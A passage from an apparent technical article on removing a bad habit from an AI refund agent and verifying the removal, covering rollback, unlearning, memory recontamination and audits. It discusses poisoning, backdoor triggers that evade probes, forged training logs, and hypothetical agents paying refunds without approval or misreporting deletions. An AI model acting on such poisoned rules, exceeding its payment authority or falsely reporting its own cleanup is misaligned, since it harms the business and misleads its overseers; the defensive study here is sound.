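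Cancelling a release keeps a model away from users but doesn't remove anything from its weights. Rai's article doesn't mention whether OpenAI will return to an earlier checkpoint, continue training the same weights or build another model on the same base. The base model would be a clean starting point if the behaviour came from the last stage of training, but every model built on that base could inherit the behaviour if it came from an earlier stage.

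### Choosing a repair, with or without a date

A plain rollback suits a fault that the shop discovers early, when the model has learned little of value since. It is also the best emergency measure. The shop can run February's model in July while the engineer prepares a better repair, as long as losing the courier system does less harm than the unapproved refunds.

Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the later training without the bad examples is the better permanent repair if the shop still has its training data and can afford the computation. Fine-tuning on a few thousand transcripts costs far less than pretraining, so many companies could repeat four monthly runs. The shop doesn't need an exact log, because an ordinary retraining run without the bad examples would also produce an agent that never learned from them.

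Unlearning in the current weights makes sense if no clean checkpoint exists or if repeating the training would cost too much. If an old checkpoint exists, MSA is worth trying first, because it did much better than the other methods on false statements. In either case, the engineer should compare the result with the old checkpoint on tests of the habit and with the current model on everything else. Removing a component is the easiest repair, but it is possible only if the company separated its training data in advance and guessed correctly where trouble would arise.

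All of this is harder when nobody knows when the agent learned the bad habit. The engineer can test the saved checkpoints for it, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. With twelve monthly checkpoints, she needs at most four rounds. This finds the month in which the habit first showed, provided it persisted from then on. The first bad examples may be older, because a habit can build up gradually, as in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, where safety scores fell over time, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

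If the engineer starts from a checkpoint already trained on bad examples, an exact replay will preserve their influence. Abdullah X's proof therefore assumes that the checkpoint is older than every example to be removed. In the MSA test with web text, a checkpoint from after the bad examples also gave a worse result. Rezaei and colleagues recommend that companies record what information a model encounters and when. With such an index, she could search for the earliest transcript with an unapproved refund instead of guessing from the model's behaviour.

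Without an index, she should go back further than the tests suggest. In a plain rollback, the agent loses another month of good learning for each extra month she goes back. If she replays the training afterwards, the agent relearns the good lessons, so going back further only takes more computation. If she trusts none of the shop's own checkpoints, she can start from the original model that the shop first fine-tuned, which is older than all its transcripts. She then has to repeat every run since and still find the bad examples, or the agent will learn the same habit again.

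## How a retracted item comes back from another place

Suppose the shop puts February's model back into service in July but overlooks Friday's summary in the memory store. When the next small refund request comes in, the agent retrieves "Small refunds: approve directly" and pays. The transcript goes into the month's training data, and the next fine-tuning trains the old habit into the clean model. This is recontamination, the return of a retracted item from another place where a copy survived.

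Fine-tuned weights can also bring a retracted item back into the memory store. If the shop cleans the store but keeps the weights, the agent still pays as it was trained to and may save a new note about the payment. That note has its own ID and date and no link to the forged ticket, so checking the store against a list of deleted records won't find it.

### The possible paths

An item can move between the agent's three places and the outside world, which here means everything the agent can reach with its tools:

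| From | Into a context | Into the memory store | Into the weights | Into the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Later turns repeat it | The agent saves a note | A transcript becomes a training example | The agent writes a file, ticket or message |
| Memory store | A search returns it | A summary absorbs it | Engineers build examples from stored records | Backups and exports copy it |
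| Weights | The model writes it from habit | Only through a context | The next run starts from the same weights, or another model trains on their output | Only through a context |
| Outside world | A tool returns it | Someone imports a document or restores a backup | Engineers train on outside data | Another agent copies it |

Most of these paths run through a context, because that is where the model reads and writes text. An engineer who controls what the harness loads and saves can therefore block most of them at once, but not fine-tuning, imports or restored backups, which bypass the harness.

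Even a little bad behavior left after unlearning can restart the loop. Suppose the agent still pays 2% of small refunds without approval, and saves a note after one in four of those payments. Each small refund then has a 0.5% chance of producing a new note. Over 200 small refunds, the chance of at least one new note is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent can then retrieve that note whenever it handles another request for a small refund.

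### Cleaning the store and the weights together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call the loop between memory and weights "backflow". Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans the memory store first and then the weights. SBU is meant to protect patients' private data, so its results concern secrecy.

In the store, SBU puts the IDs of the deleted memories on a blocklist, and searches skip everything on it. It then follows a dependency graph to the summaries and other items derived from those memories, and removes the ones that have no other source. The paper is inconsistent about items with other sources. Its formulas remove them too, but the software it describes keeps them. If the software keeps them, Friday's summary could survive, as it could in dependency-guided repair.

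For the weights, SBU minimises

*L*r + λ*T*² KL(*p*θ ‖ *p*rand)

The first term is the loss on the retain set. The second measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set, *p*θ, are from those of a model with random weights, *p*rand. λ sets the strength of the forgetting, and *T* is a temperature that flattens both sets of predictions before the comparison. A model with random weights spreads its probability over many tokens, so this training makes the model do the same on the forget set, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it assign high probability to wrong answers.

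Making a model uncertain is a sensible way to remove a secret but a poor way to remove a bad lesson. If the shop's model could only pay, refuse or ask for approval, and gave each option equal probability, it would still pay without approval a third of the time. An agent that never saw the forged ticket would ask. The engineer could train the weights on corrected examples instead, and take only the order of the steps from SBU.

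The team tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a store of 2,000 memories. In one test, they removed 100 questions from the medical exam set MedQA:

| What the method cleaned | Accuracy on the removed questions | Accuracy on other test questions | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Store only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
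| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

A membership inference score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changing the weights caused most of the drop in accuracy on the removed questions. Cleaning the store as well lowered it by only 1.3 points more, about as much as accuracy varied between runs, but also made the attack harder.

A model that had never seen the removed questions would probably do about as well on them as on the other test questions, where SBU scored 92.5%, so the 73% isn't what retraction would produce. SBU's reported 24.8% improvement in privacy is relative to the weakest method tested. Relative to gradient ascent, the best competitor, the improvement is about 17%.

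Wang and colleagues also had an agent store two medical questions and then delete one. Searches found that question every time before the deletion and never afterwards. This shows that the deletion worked, but not that SBU keeps the item from coming back. The most direct evidence of backflow is a single case study, in which an item came back after the team cleaned only one of the two places.

### Adding memory and search to unlearned models

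In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how unlearned models behave as parts of an agent. Their benchmark, AUBench, uses the 200 invented authors from TOFU. They took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B fine-tuned on these authors and made them unlearn ten authors using gradient difference, NPO and KL minimization, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Then they connected the models to a memory store, a search tool over local web pages, or both.

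The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so they concern secrecy. In each cell, the first number is for the forgotten authors and the second for the others:

| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL minimization | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
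| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 on the forgotten authors and 50.2 on the others, and Qwen scored 43.6 and 43.4.

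Memory raised the score on the forgotten authors for five of the six unlearned models. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore unlearned answers. According to the caption of their overview diagram, neither the memory store nor the web pages contained any record of the forgotten authors, but the dataset description mentions profiles of all 200 authors. If the caption is right, the store can't have supplied the missing facts. Notes about other authors may have shown the model how such answers are usually worded, which raises the score without recovering any facts, or they may have helped it recall facts that were still in its weights.

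Search lowered the scores on both groups of authors for all six models. The agents also lost answers they were supposed to keep, so the drop shows general damage rather than better forgetting. Qwen left between 24% and 58% of its answers empty when it had only the search tool. Llama almost never left answers empty, but its answers also got worse. The researchers didn't test the original models with search, so it's unclear whether unlearning had damaged the models' use of tools.

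Connecting memory and search also changed the ranking of the three unlearned Qwen models. The one trained with KL minimization revealed the least on its own but the most with both connected, so a company that tested only the model would have chosen the method that did worst in the finished agent. Most of the increase must have come from the memory, because the model used the search tool for only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors.

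### Looking up what the weights no longer hold

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, got the opposite result with tools. They used NPO to make Qwen3 4B unlearn facts from the Harry Potter books and, in a separate test, facts about public figures. Then they gave it web search and local databases on the same subjects. Higher scores mean that the model revealed more:

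| Model | Harry Potter | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Unlearned, without tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |
| Original, with tools | 43.3 | 74.6 |

With tools, the unlearned model scored within 6 points of the original model on public figures and within 13.5 points on Harry Potter. Chen and colleagues call this tool-mediated recovery. They also found that unlearned models generally used their tools more often on the forgotten subjects.

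At least three differences could explain why tools helped here and hurt in AUBench:

- **The contents of the tools.** Here the databases held the forgotten facts, while AUBench's pages may not have. In one AUBench example, the agent was asked about the author Raven Marais and described the childhood of another invented author, Simon Makoni.
- **The condition of the models.** With tools, the 4B model also answered more questions about related people it wasn't meant to forget, so it could evidently still use a search. AUBench's models got worse even on authors they were meant to remember.
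- **The scoring.** AUBench's score falls when an answer contains extra words. If the correct answer has 20 words and the agent gives all of them in an answer of 80, it gets only 40 out of 100. The test on public figures counts only how much of the correct answer appears, so the same response could get full marks.

Training the unlearned model further with rewards reduced the recovery. The model earned the most for not revealing a forgotten fact, lost points for searching for one, and lost the most for stating one. The agent's scores fell from 29.8 to 15.8 on Harry Potter and from 68.6 to 47.5 on public figures.

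If the goal is secrecy, forgetting has failed when the agent can find the fact again with a tool. Retraction hasn't necessarily failed, because an agent that never learned the fact would look it up too. Training the shop's agent not to search for refund rules would do harm, since it needs to find the real policy. The problem is the forged notice, which any search of the ticket system can still return, so the engineer should exclude that ticket from the search and leave the agent's use of the tool unchanged.

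### Bad lessons in training data that looks clean

Engineers who fine-tune a model repeatedly often keep a replay buffer, a collection of old examples that they mix into each new run so that the model keeps its earlier skills. Suppose the shop's buffer holds 10,000 examples, and each monthly run draws 2,000 of them at random. A single bad transcript left in the buffer has a 20% chance of returning in any month and a 93% chance of returning at least once in a year (1 − 0.8¹²). If 100 remain, about 20 return every month. If a retain set contains unapproved refunds, the unlearning run will likewise train the model on them again.

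Cutting the bad actions out of transcripts may not be enough. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of agents at work, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. In a second version, Gemini removed those steps. Dixit then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B on different datasets and measured how often each leaked confidential information in a test scenario:

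| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Records written without harmful steps from the start | 15.5% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

This result concerns behaviour, and the leaking was a different kind of harm from the harmful steps in the records. Removing those steps made no measurable difference. But more than half of the increase also appeared with records that never contained harmful steps, so the harmful instructions to the writing model explain only part of the increase. Dixit tested one model with a single prompt for each scenario, and other tests for scheming found none.

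A model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A teacher model, prompted to love cats, continued lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named cats.

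One explanation requires the student and the teacher to start from the same weights. Suppose training on a trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step **Δ**. The teacher's outputs on any input change by about **JΔ**, where **J** holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to match these outputs by minimising the squared error, its first step is η**J**ᵀ**JΔ**, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with **Δ** is η‖**JΔ**‖², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's step, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the starting weights differ. It also doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, where the teacher got its preference from a prompt rather than from training.

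Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained small adapters of the right size, weakened when the adapters were smaller or larger, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

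Ordinary text seems to carry traits more reliably than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a hidden bias passed between different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. Shared starting weights can't explain a transfer between unrelated models.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, show that such a bias can be easier to find in a whole dataset than in single examples. They embed each answer, subtract the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, average the differences, and look for the terms closest to that average. When the clean model was a clean version of the teacher, one of the 20 closest terms was related to the bias in 97% of cases, with 7% false alarms. With other clean models, they found the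 bias in 57% of cases, with 11% false alarms.

The shop's February checkpoint is a clean version of its teacher, so the shop could have that model answer the tickets from March to June and compare the answers. But the signal would be much weaker than in Jürß and Liò's datasets, because every example in those came from a biased teacher, while most of the shop's transcripts have nothing to do with refunds.

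The same problem arises if the shop has trained a smaller, cheaper model on the agent's answers. The smaller model may have learned the refund habit even if none of those answers contains an unapproved payment. Repairing the original agent doesn't change the smaller model, and the habit can come back if the shop later trains on the smaller model's answers. The shop therefore needs to record which models were trained on each model's output.

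### What the agent wrote and reads back

When the agent pays a refund, it also writes in the ticket, "Paid directly, refunds under $500 are exempt." In August it searches old tickets for a similar case and finds its own comment. The comment would look like a new, independent source to a system such as Linera. The same can happen with a help page the agent has edited, an email it has sent or a file of instructions it keeps for itself.

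The harness could prevent this by giving each outgoing text an ID and saving the list of inputs behind it. When a tool later returns the text, the harness can look up the ID and restore the missing link between the text and those inputs. This fails if someone copies the text into another document. For old texts without an ID, the engineer can at least search by author and date, since most ticket systems record which account wrote each comment.

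A retracted item can also come back from another agent. Suppose the shop's accounting agent reads the refund comments and saves "small refunds are exempt" in its own memory. If the engineer cleans the refund agent on Monday and the accounting agent on Tuesday, the accounting agent can pass the rule back on Monday night. Wang, Wang and colleagues list this as a limit of SBU, because its dependency graph may not capture information passed between agents.

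### An order of cleaning for the shop

The engineer discovers the habit in July. The forged notice has reached the store, the ticket comments, the accounting agent and four months of fine-tuning. She could work in this order:

1. **Stop the loop.** She blocks payments without an approval number, turns off the saving of new memories and postpones the next fine-tuning. Otherwise the agents could refill each place as soon as she has cleaned it. The block is only suppression, but it prevents further losses while she works.
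2. **Save the logs and trace the copies.** She follows the forged ticket through the store, the transcripts, the training data and the outside systems. This has to come before any deletion, because deleting an item can destroy the links to the items made from it.
3. **Withdraw all known copies together.** She takes the ticket, the agent's comments and the affected memories of both agents out of every search. If she left one out, an agent could read it and repeat it to the other.
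4. **Close open sessions and clear their caches.** Old sessions still contain the rule. If she closed them before the third step, the new sessions could retrieve it again.
5. **Put February's model into service.** The July model might write the refund rule into anything it produced, including a repaired summary.
6. **Rebuild the withdrawn memories.** February's model rewrites them from the original messages, without the forged ticket.
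7. **Clean the training data and retrain.** She removes the affected transcripts from the monthly datasets, the replay buffer and any retain set. February's model can write replacements, which is why it needs a clean store first. She then repeats the later training and retrains any student models.
8. **Turn saving back on, and fine-tuning last.** If she missed a copy, it is likely to show up in new notes, which she can delete far more easily than a habit in the weights.

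SBU also cleans the memory before the weights, so that the new training doesn't pick up old content from the store. The shop works on the memory in two separate steps, because withdrawing a bad summary doesn't require a model but writing a new one does. If the shop has no clean checkpoint and has to use unlearning, the engineer can have an unrelated model rewrite the summaries.

Backups don't fit into this order, because the shop may not restore one for months. The engineer should keep the list of withdrawn items outside the store and apply it again after every restore. Without that list, restoring a backup after a disk failure in December could bring the forged notice back.

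## Verifying that a removal worked

After July's clean-up, the manager asks the engineer whether the refund habit is gone. She can offer five kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Context | Memory store | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality with a reference state | The state matches one produced without the listed items | Easy, by comparing two texts | Possible if the rebuild fixes the model's randomness | Possible with a bit-exact replay |
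| An audited procedure with complete provenance | Nothing on the removal list, or derived from it, went into the state | Available if the harness logs its prompts | Available if the system recorded every parent | Available for retraining; for approximate unlearning, it shows only that the method ran |
| Comparison with a clean twin | The agent behaves like one that never received the item, on the requests tested | Easy, with a branch from before the item | Needs a store built without the item | Needs a clean checkpoint or a retrained model |
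| Behavioural probes | The agent rarely fails on the kinds of request tested | Available | Available | Available |
| The agent's own statement | Only that the agent produced the statement | Available | Available | Available |

Even a perfect match with the reference doesn't show that the engineer found all the bad transcripts. If she missed some, a colleague could reproduce her retrained weights bit for bit and the agent might still pay without approval. An audit can likewise show that she removed everything on her list, but not that the list was complete.

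An agent's statement that it has deleted something is weak evidence, because it may not have deleted anything. Xie and colleagues point out that a system that keeps the whole conversation in the prompt has no store to edit, so a request to delete something only tests whether the model follows instructions. The statement may also be true of only one of the places where the information is stored. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately. If the shop's agent replies "I no longer follow the rule that refunds under $500 need no approval", it still has the rule in some form, because an agent that never saw the ticket couldn't name it.

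### Why weights can't show which data produced them

A customer may want proof that the shop's model never trained on her messages. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the weights can't provide this proof, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

In the one-weight model, each batch moves θ by half the average of (*z* − θ). If θ starts at 0, the batch [8, 2] moves it to 2.5, and so does [4, 6]. Someone who sees only the 2.5 can't tell whether the model trained on the 8.

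In a large network, an exact match is much harder to find, but bigger batches make close matches more common. Let σ² be the total variance of the update that a single random example would cause. For a batch of *b* examples, the variance of the average update is σ²/*b*, and the chance that it lies at least ε from the mean is at most

σ² / (*b*ε²)

With σ = 1, at least 90% of batches of 1,000 examples produce an update within ε = 0.1 of the mean. Most of these batches are therefore close substitutes for one another.

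A company could also hand over its training log, which lists every checkpoint and the batch that led to the next one. A verifier would repeat each step and accept it if the recomputed weights were close enough to the logged ones. But the company could keep the checkpoints and replace each logged batch that contained the customer's messages with a batch that leaves them out and has nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tested it on a small classifier of handwritten digits by drawing random batches from the remaining images and choosing the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps came within about 10⁻⁶ of the logged weights. When they drew batches from a pool of only 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

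A company could claim to have retrained a model without the data when it hadn't changed the model at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can only check whether the company ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

Removal is still possible, and an honest engineer can still know what she trained on. Forging a training log matters when the company wants to deceive the auditor, and the shop's engineer has no reason to forge her own. If the model still misbehaves, the removal has failed, even though some clean dataset might happen to produce the July weights. The shop wants the agent it would have had without the forged ticket, and that agent would ask for approval.

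### Checking a training log

Forging is harder to hide than the first experiments suggested. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged steps with those in honest ones. Honest recomputation also has small errors, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round differently. In standard precision, the largest honest error on the same processor was about 10⁻⁶. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger.

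Replacing one example in a large batch is easier to hide. The forged error was then about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, and batches of 100, the forged error was sometimes no larger than the honest one. Forging also worked better late in training, when the model's loss on the example was low and the example hardly affected the update.

Whether a verifier can detect a forgery also depends on its hardware. On the same processor, with the software set to add numbers in a fixed order, honest recomputation had no error, so any difference would expose a forgery. Between two different processors, the same setting produced honest errors of about 10⁻⁶ for a digit classifier, the same size as the errors in the best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues. A verifier who tolerated errors of that size to avoid rejecting honest companies might therefore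 accept a forgery. The largest model in these tests had 5.7 million weights, so they don't show how large the errors would be for a language model.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) takes the choice of batches away from the trainer by selecting them with randomness that anyone can verify but the trainer can't manipulate. It also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm a computation without seeing the data. A random batch may still contain a near-copy of the removed example, so the trainer must also prove how similar the updates from the other examples are. As a simpler precaution, the shop could give an outside party a fingerprint of the dataset and the random seed before each training run, so that it couldn't choose convenient batches afterwards.

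Approximate unlearning has no step-by-step check against a clean run. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model generally can't be audited, and proposes a statistical test of independence that doesn't need that model. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) requires every unlearning algorithm to come with a certificate, a guarantee about what it removes, and treats test results as helpful but not enough on their own for privacy.

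### Comparing the agent with a clean twin

A clean twin has gone through the same events as the repaired agent, except for the bad item. In AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues subtract the twin's recovery rate from that of the agent that received and deleted the secret:

ΔRec = Rec(exposed, then deleted) − Rec(never exposed)

The difference shows how much of the recovery comes from exposure rather than guessing. The researchers still count every correct answer as a disclosure, regardless of the twin's answer, because revealing a secret is harmful even if another agent could have guessed it.

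For a bad habit, comparing the repaired agent with the twin shows whether retraction worked. If both skip approval in 3% of cases, the test has found no influence from the forged ticket. The shop may still need to fix the 3%, but removing more data won't help. With 300 requests per agent, chance could produce a gap of almost 3 percentage points, so a small difference doesn't prove that the repair failed.

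Comparing an agent with its twin doesn't correct for a badly written test. When Saleh and colleagues first scored two of their models, Mistral and Phi-3, neither seemed to reveal the secret, because the instructions told the models to put the answer in one field and the scoring program read another. In a later test that kept the raw replies, the secret appeared in 77 of 104 replies from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3. In the shop, a test that checks only for calls to the refund tool would miss an agent that now gives the same customers store credit instead.

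A strict pass mark can also hide partial failures. In another test, the researchers removed one of the three parts of each secret from the store. None of the models could reconstruct the complete secret, but they revealed each remaining part in 66% to 100% of cases. Similarly, the shop's agent might ask the manager for approval but pay before getting a reply.

Testing the agent with and without its memory store helps locate what remains of the bad experience. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) did something similar with a model that looks up facts in an external database, and found that nearly all the correct answers it still gave after a deletion came from retrieval. The shop's model was fine-tuned on the bad transcripts, so more of what remains could be in its weights.

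A memory store needs a further check, because a record may still exist even if the store's search no longer finds it. Lin and colleagues' MemCut benchmark tests a store first through its normal search and then by giving the surviving records directly to a model. If the model recovers the removed information in the second test, a differently worded search might also recover it.

### How many clean probes are enough

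Suppose the repaired agent handles 300 small refunds without a mistake. To see what this proves, let *p* be the share of requests on which it fails. The chance of *n* clean probes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 300 clean probes, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. She needs 3,000 clean probes to say with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%.

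A failure rate of 1% may still be too high. An agent that handles 200 small refunds a month and fails 1% of the time has an 87% chance of making at least one unapproved payment in a given month.

The same rule applies when a published test reports zero recoveries. Ameur and colleagues tested Linera with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that an attacker could recover all 35 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion and none after Linera's. On its own, this result shows only that the recovery rate is below about 9%. Linera's cryptographic proof gives a much stronger guarantee, provided that the lineage is complete and the proof's other assumptions hold.

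The calculation assumes that the probes are independent and resemble the requests the agent will receive. Sending the same message 300 times tests only that message. If all the probes come from polite customers with an order number, they don't show how the agent treats an angry customer who doesn't have one.

A behaviour with a rare trigger can pass almost any test of this kind. Suppose the agent skips approval whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and one in 10,000 test requests contains it. The chance of 300 clean probes is then 97%. The bound of 1% is still correct, because the average failure rate is only 0.01%, but an attacker can use the phrase every time. The engineer would need about 30,000 probes to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once. A trigger made of three rare words, as in the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, might never appear in ordinary requests.

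Triggers in a memory store are easier to handle, because the engineer can read the records. Some poisoned records affect the agent only when a request concerns a certain topic. In one attack that Lin and colleagues describe, the poison worked in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved it, but in only 35.6% of cases overall. The engineer should therefore log which records each probe retrieves, because the test can't show the effect of a suspect record that no probe retrieved.

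Lin and colleagues turn this kind of testing into a criterion they call verified forgetting. For a deleted item *X* and a query *q* drawn from a stated distribution of probes, it requires

*P*(*q* exposes *X* after the deletion) ≤ ε

The tester has to set ε before the test and state which parts of the system the probes can reach. She also has to show that the probes can find the item when it hasn't been deleted, because otherwise the test would pass whether or not the deletion worked. The criterion is about secrecy, but the shop can adapt it by replacing "exposes *X*" with "leads to an unapproved payment".

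### Tests for residue that ordinary requests miss

More specialised tests can reveal residue that ordinary requests don't bring out, but each can also raise false alarms:

| Test | A pass suggests | A failure suggests | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's predictions on the removed example are no longer unusual | A trace of the example remains | The model trained on a similar text, such as a corrected transcript |
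| Reworded or multi-step requests | The repair doesn't depend on one wording | The repair covered only some ways of asking | The request itself suggests the bad action |
| Relearning | The repaired agent learns the habit no faster than the twin | The habit was still partly stored | Both learn it quickly from related knowledge |
| Internal activations | They resemble the twin's | A pattern from the faulty model remains | The model represents the bad rule in order to reject it |
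| Quantization | The repair survives rounding of the weights | Small changes to the weights were hiding the habit | Rounding has damaged the model in general |

Each of these tests distinguishes real residue from a false alarm by comparing the agent with its clean twin, which never had the bad experience. If the twin also pays without approval when given the same request, the request caused the payment.

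**Reworded and multi-step requests.** Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which rephrased prompts recovered a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned. The engineer could ask for the refund in another language, or split the request over several turns, so that the customer first confirms the amount and then asks the agent to "finish it". A failure on these requests is direct evidence about the agent's behaviour.

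**Membership inference.** One common version takes the *k*% of tokens in a text to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A high average suggests that the model has seen the text before. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show how misleading this can be. They made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. Then they briefly trained it on the removed texts again. The results for gradient ascent at two learning rates were:

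| Model | Accuracy on removed texts | Accuracy on kept texts | Membership inference score | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 65.5% | 70.8 | 0 |
| Lower rate, after unlearning | 9.1% | 6.2% | 23.2 | 11.5 |
| Lower rate, after relearning | 80.0% | 65.0% | 68.0 | 1.4 |
| Higher rate, after unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.1 | 133.2 |
| Higher rate, after relearning | 2.1% | 1.8% | 74.5 | 104.6 |

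In the last row, the membership inference score is higher than the original model's, although the model can no longer do anything useful with the texts. A very low score isn't a good sign either. A score of 23.2 is far below the 50 that random guessing would give, so an attacker could reverse the attack's predictions and be right more often than with the original model. This works because the unlearned model is unusually bad at the removed texts.

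**Relearning.** At the lower rate, unlearning seemed to have erased what the model knew, but a short training run on only the removed texts brought it back. Xu and colleagues call this reversible forgetting. Accuracy on the kept texts also recovered, from 6.2% to 65.0%, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the model's general ability without destroying it.

Recovered accuracy on the removed texts is harder to interpret, because training on a text also teaches it again. The main comparison doesn't include a model that had never seen those texts, so it doesn't show how fast such a model would have learned them. Deeb and Roger's retraining test avoids this problem by leaving the tested facts out of the retraining. Retraining on unrelated material also avoids it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a few unrelated examples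 brought back most of the hazardous capabilities that a leading method had supposedly removed. Those examples can't have taught the model the capabilities, so the capabilities must still have been in the weights.

The shop's agent already knows how to send payments and please customers, so even a clean twin could learn to skip approvals from a few transcripts. If the repaired agent picks up the habit after 10 examples and the twin after 12, there is little sign that the habit survived the removal. If the twin needs 200, much of it probably did. The engineer should run this test on a copy of the repaired agent, keep the copy's output out of the training data, and delete the copy afterward.

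In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never achieved forgetting that was both permanent and limited to the removed texts. Retraining on 10% of the removed texts restored performance. They came closest with a method that changes only selected weights. It cut accuracy on the removed texts from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the kept texts raised it only to 46.9%. But this was an easier test because the retraining included none of the removed texts, and accuracy on the kept texts had dropped by almost 10 percentage points.

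**Internal activations.** The distance in the table is how far the model's activations moved from those of the original. For each layer, the researchers measured the shift along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most, then averaged over the layers. The two learning rates had similarly severe effects on accuracy, but the distance was 11.5 in the case that proved reversible and 133.2 in the other, so it gave an early sign of whether the abilities would return.

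The engineer needs to compare the repaired model with both the faulty model and a clean twin, because distance from the faulty model alone doesn't show whether the removal worked. The model with the distance of 133.2 was far from the faulty model, but it had lost everything else along with the habit. A successfully repaired model may also remain close to the faulty one, since the faulty model and a clean twin may process most requests almost identically.

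**Quantization.** Companies often quantize a model's weights, storing them with fewer digits, to make the model cheaper to run. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that this can bring back forgotten knowledge. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.47. Rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5, which erases the change. The shop should therefore test the compressed version that customers will use, not just the model the engineer repaired. Quantizing the key-value cache, which holds saved context, can also change behaviour. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which this changed when a model refused requests but hardly affected its general ability to predict text.

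A model can pass several of these tests and still fail a relearning test. It may pass the others because it is too damaged to answer. When repeated unlearning caused a reversible collapse in a model's performance, Xu and colleagues couldn't restore it with adversarial prompts, quantization or five worked examples in the context, but they could with further training.

### A checklist for the refund agent

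The engineer has put February's model back into service, rebuilt the store and repeated the later training without the bad transcripts. She keeps an isolated copy of the faulty July agent for comparison, and builds a twin from February's model and a store that never contained the forged ticket. All tests use a simulated payment tool.

1. **Write down the claim.** For example: "In new sessions, the agent pays fewer than 1% of refunds under $500 without approval." She sets the limit before seeing any results.
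2. **Test the test.** She runs the probes on the faulty agent. If they don't produce unapproved payments there, a clean result for the repaired agent means nothing.
3. **Compare the context.** She checks that the repaired agent and the twin receive the same text for the same request, apart from harmless differences in the rebuilt memories, and that the serving system doesn't reuse old caches.
4. **Audit the store.** Every item in the forged ticket's closure should be out of service. She also reads what the store returns for 50 differently worded refund requests, in case the provenance graph missed a paraphrase.
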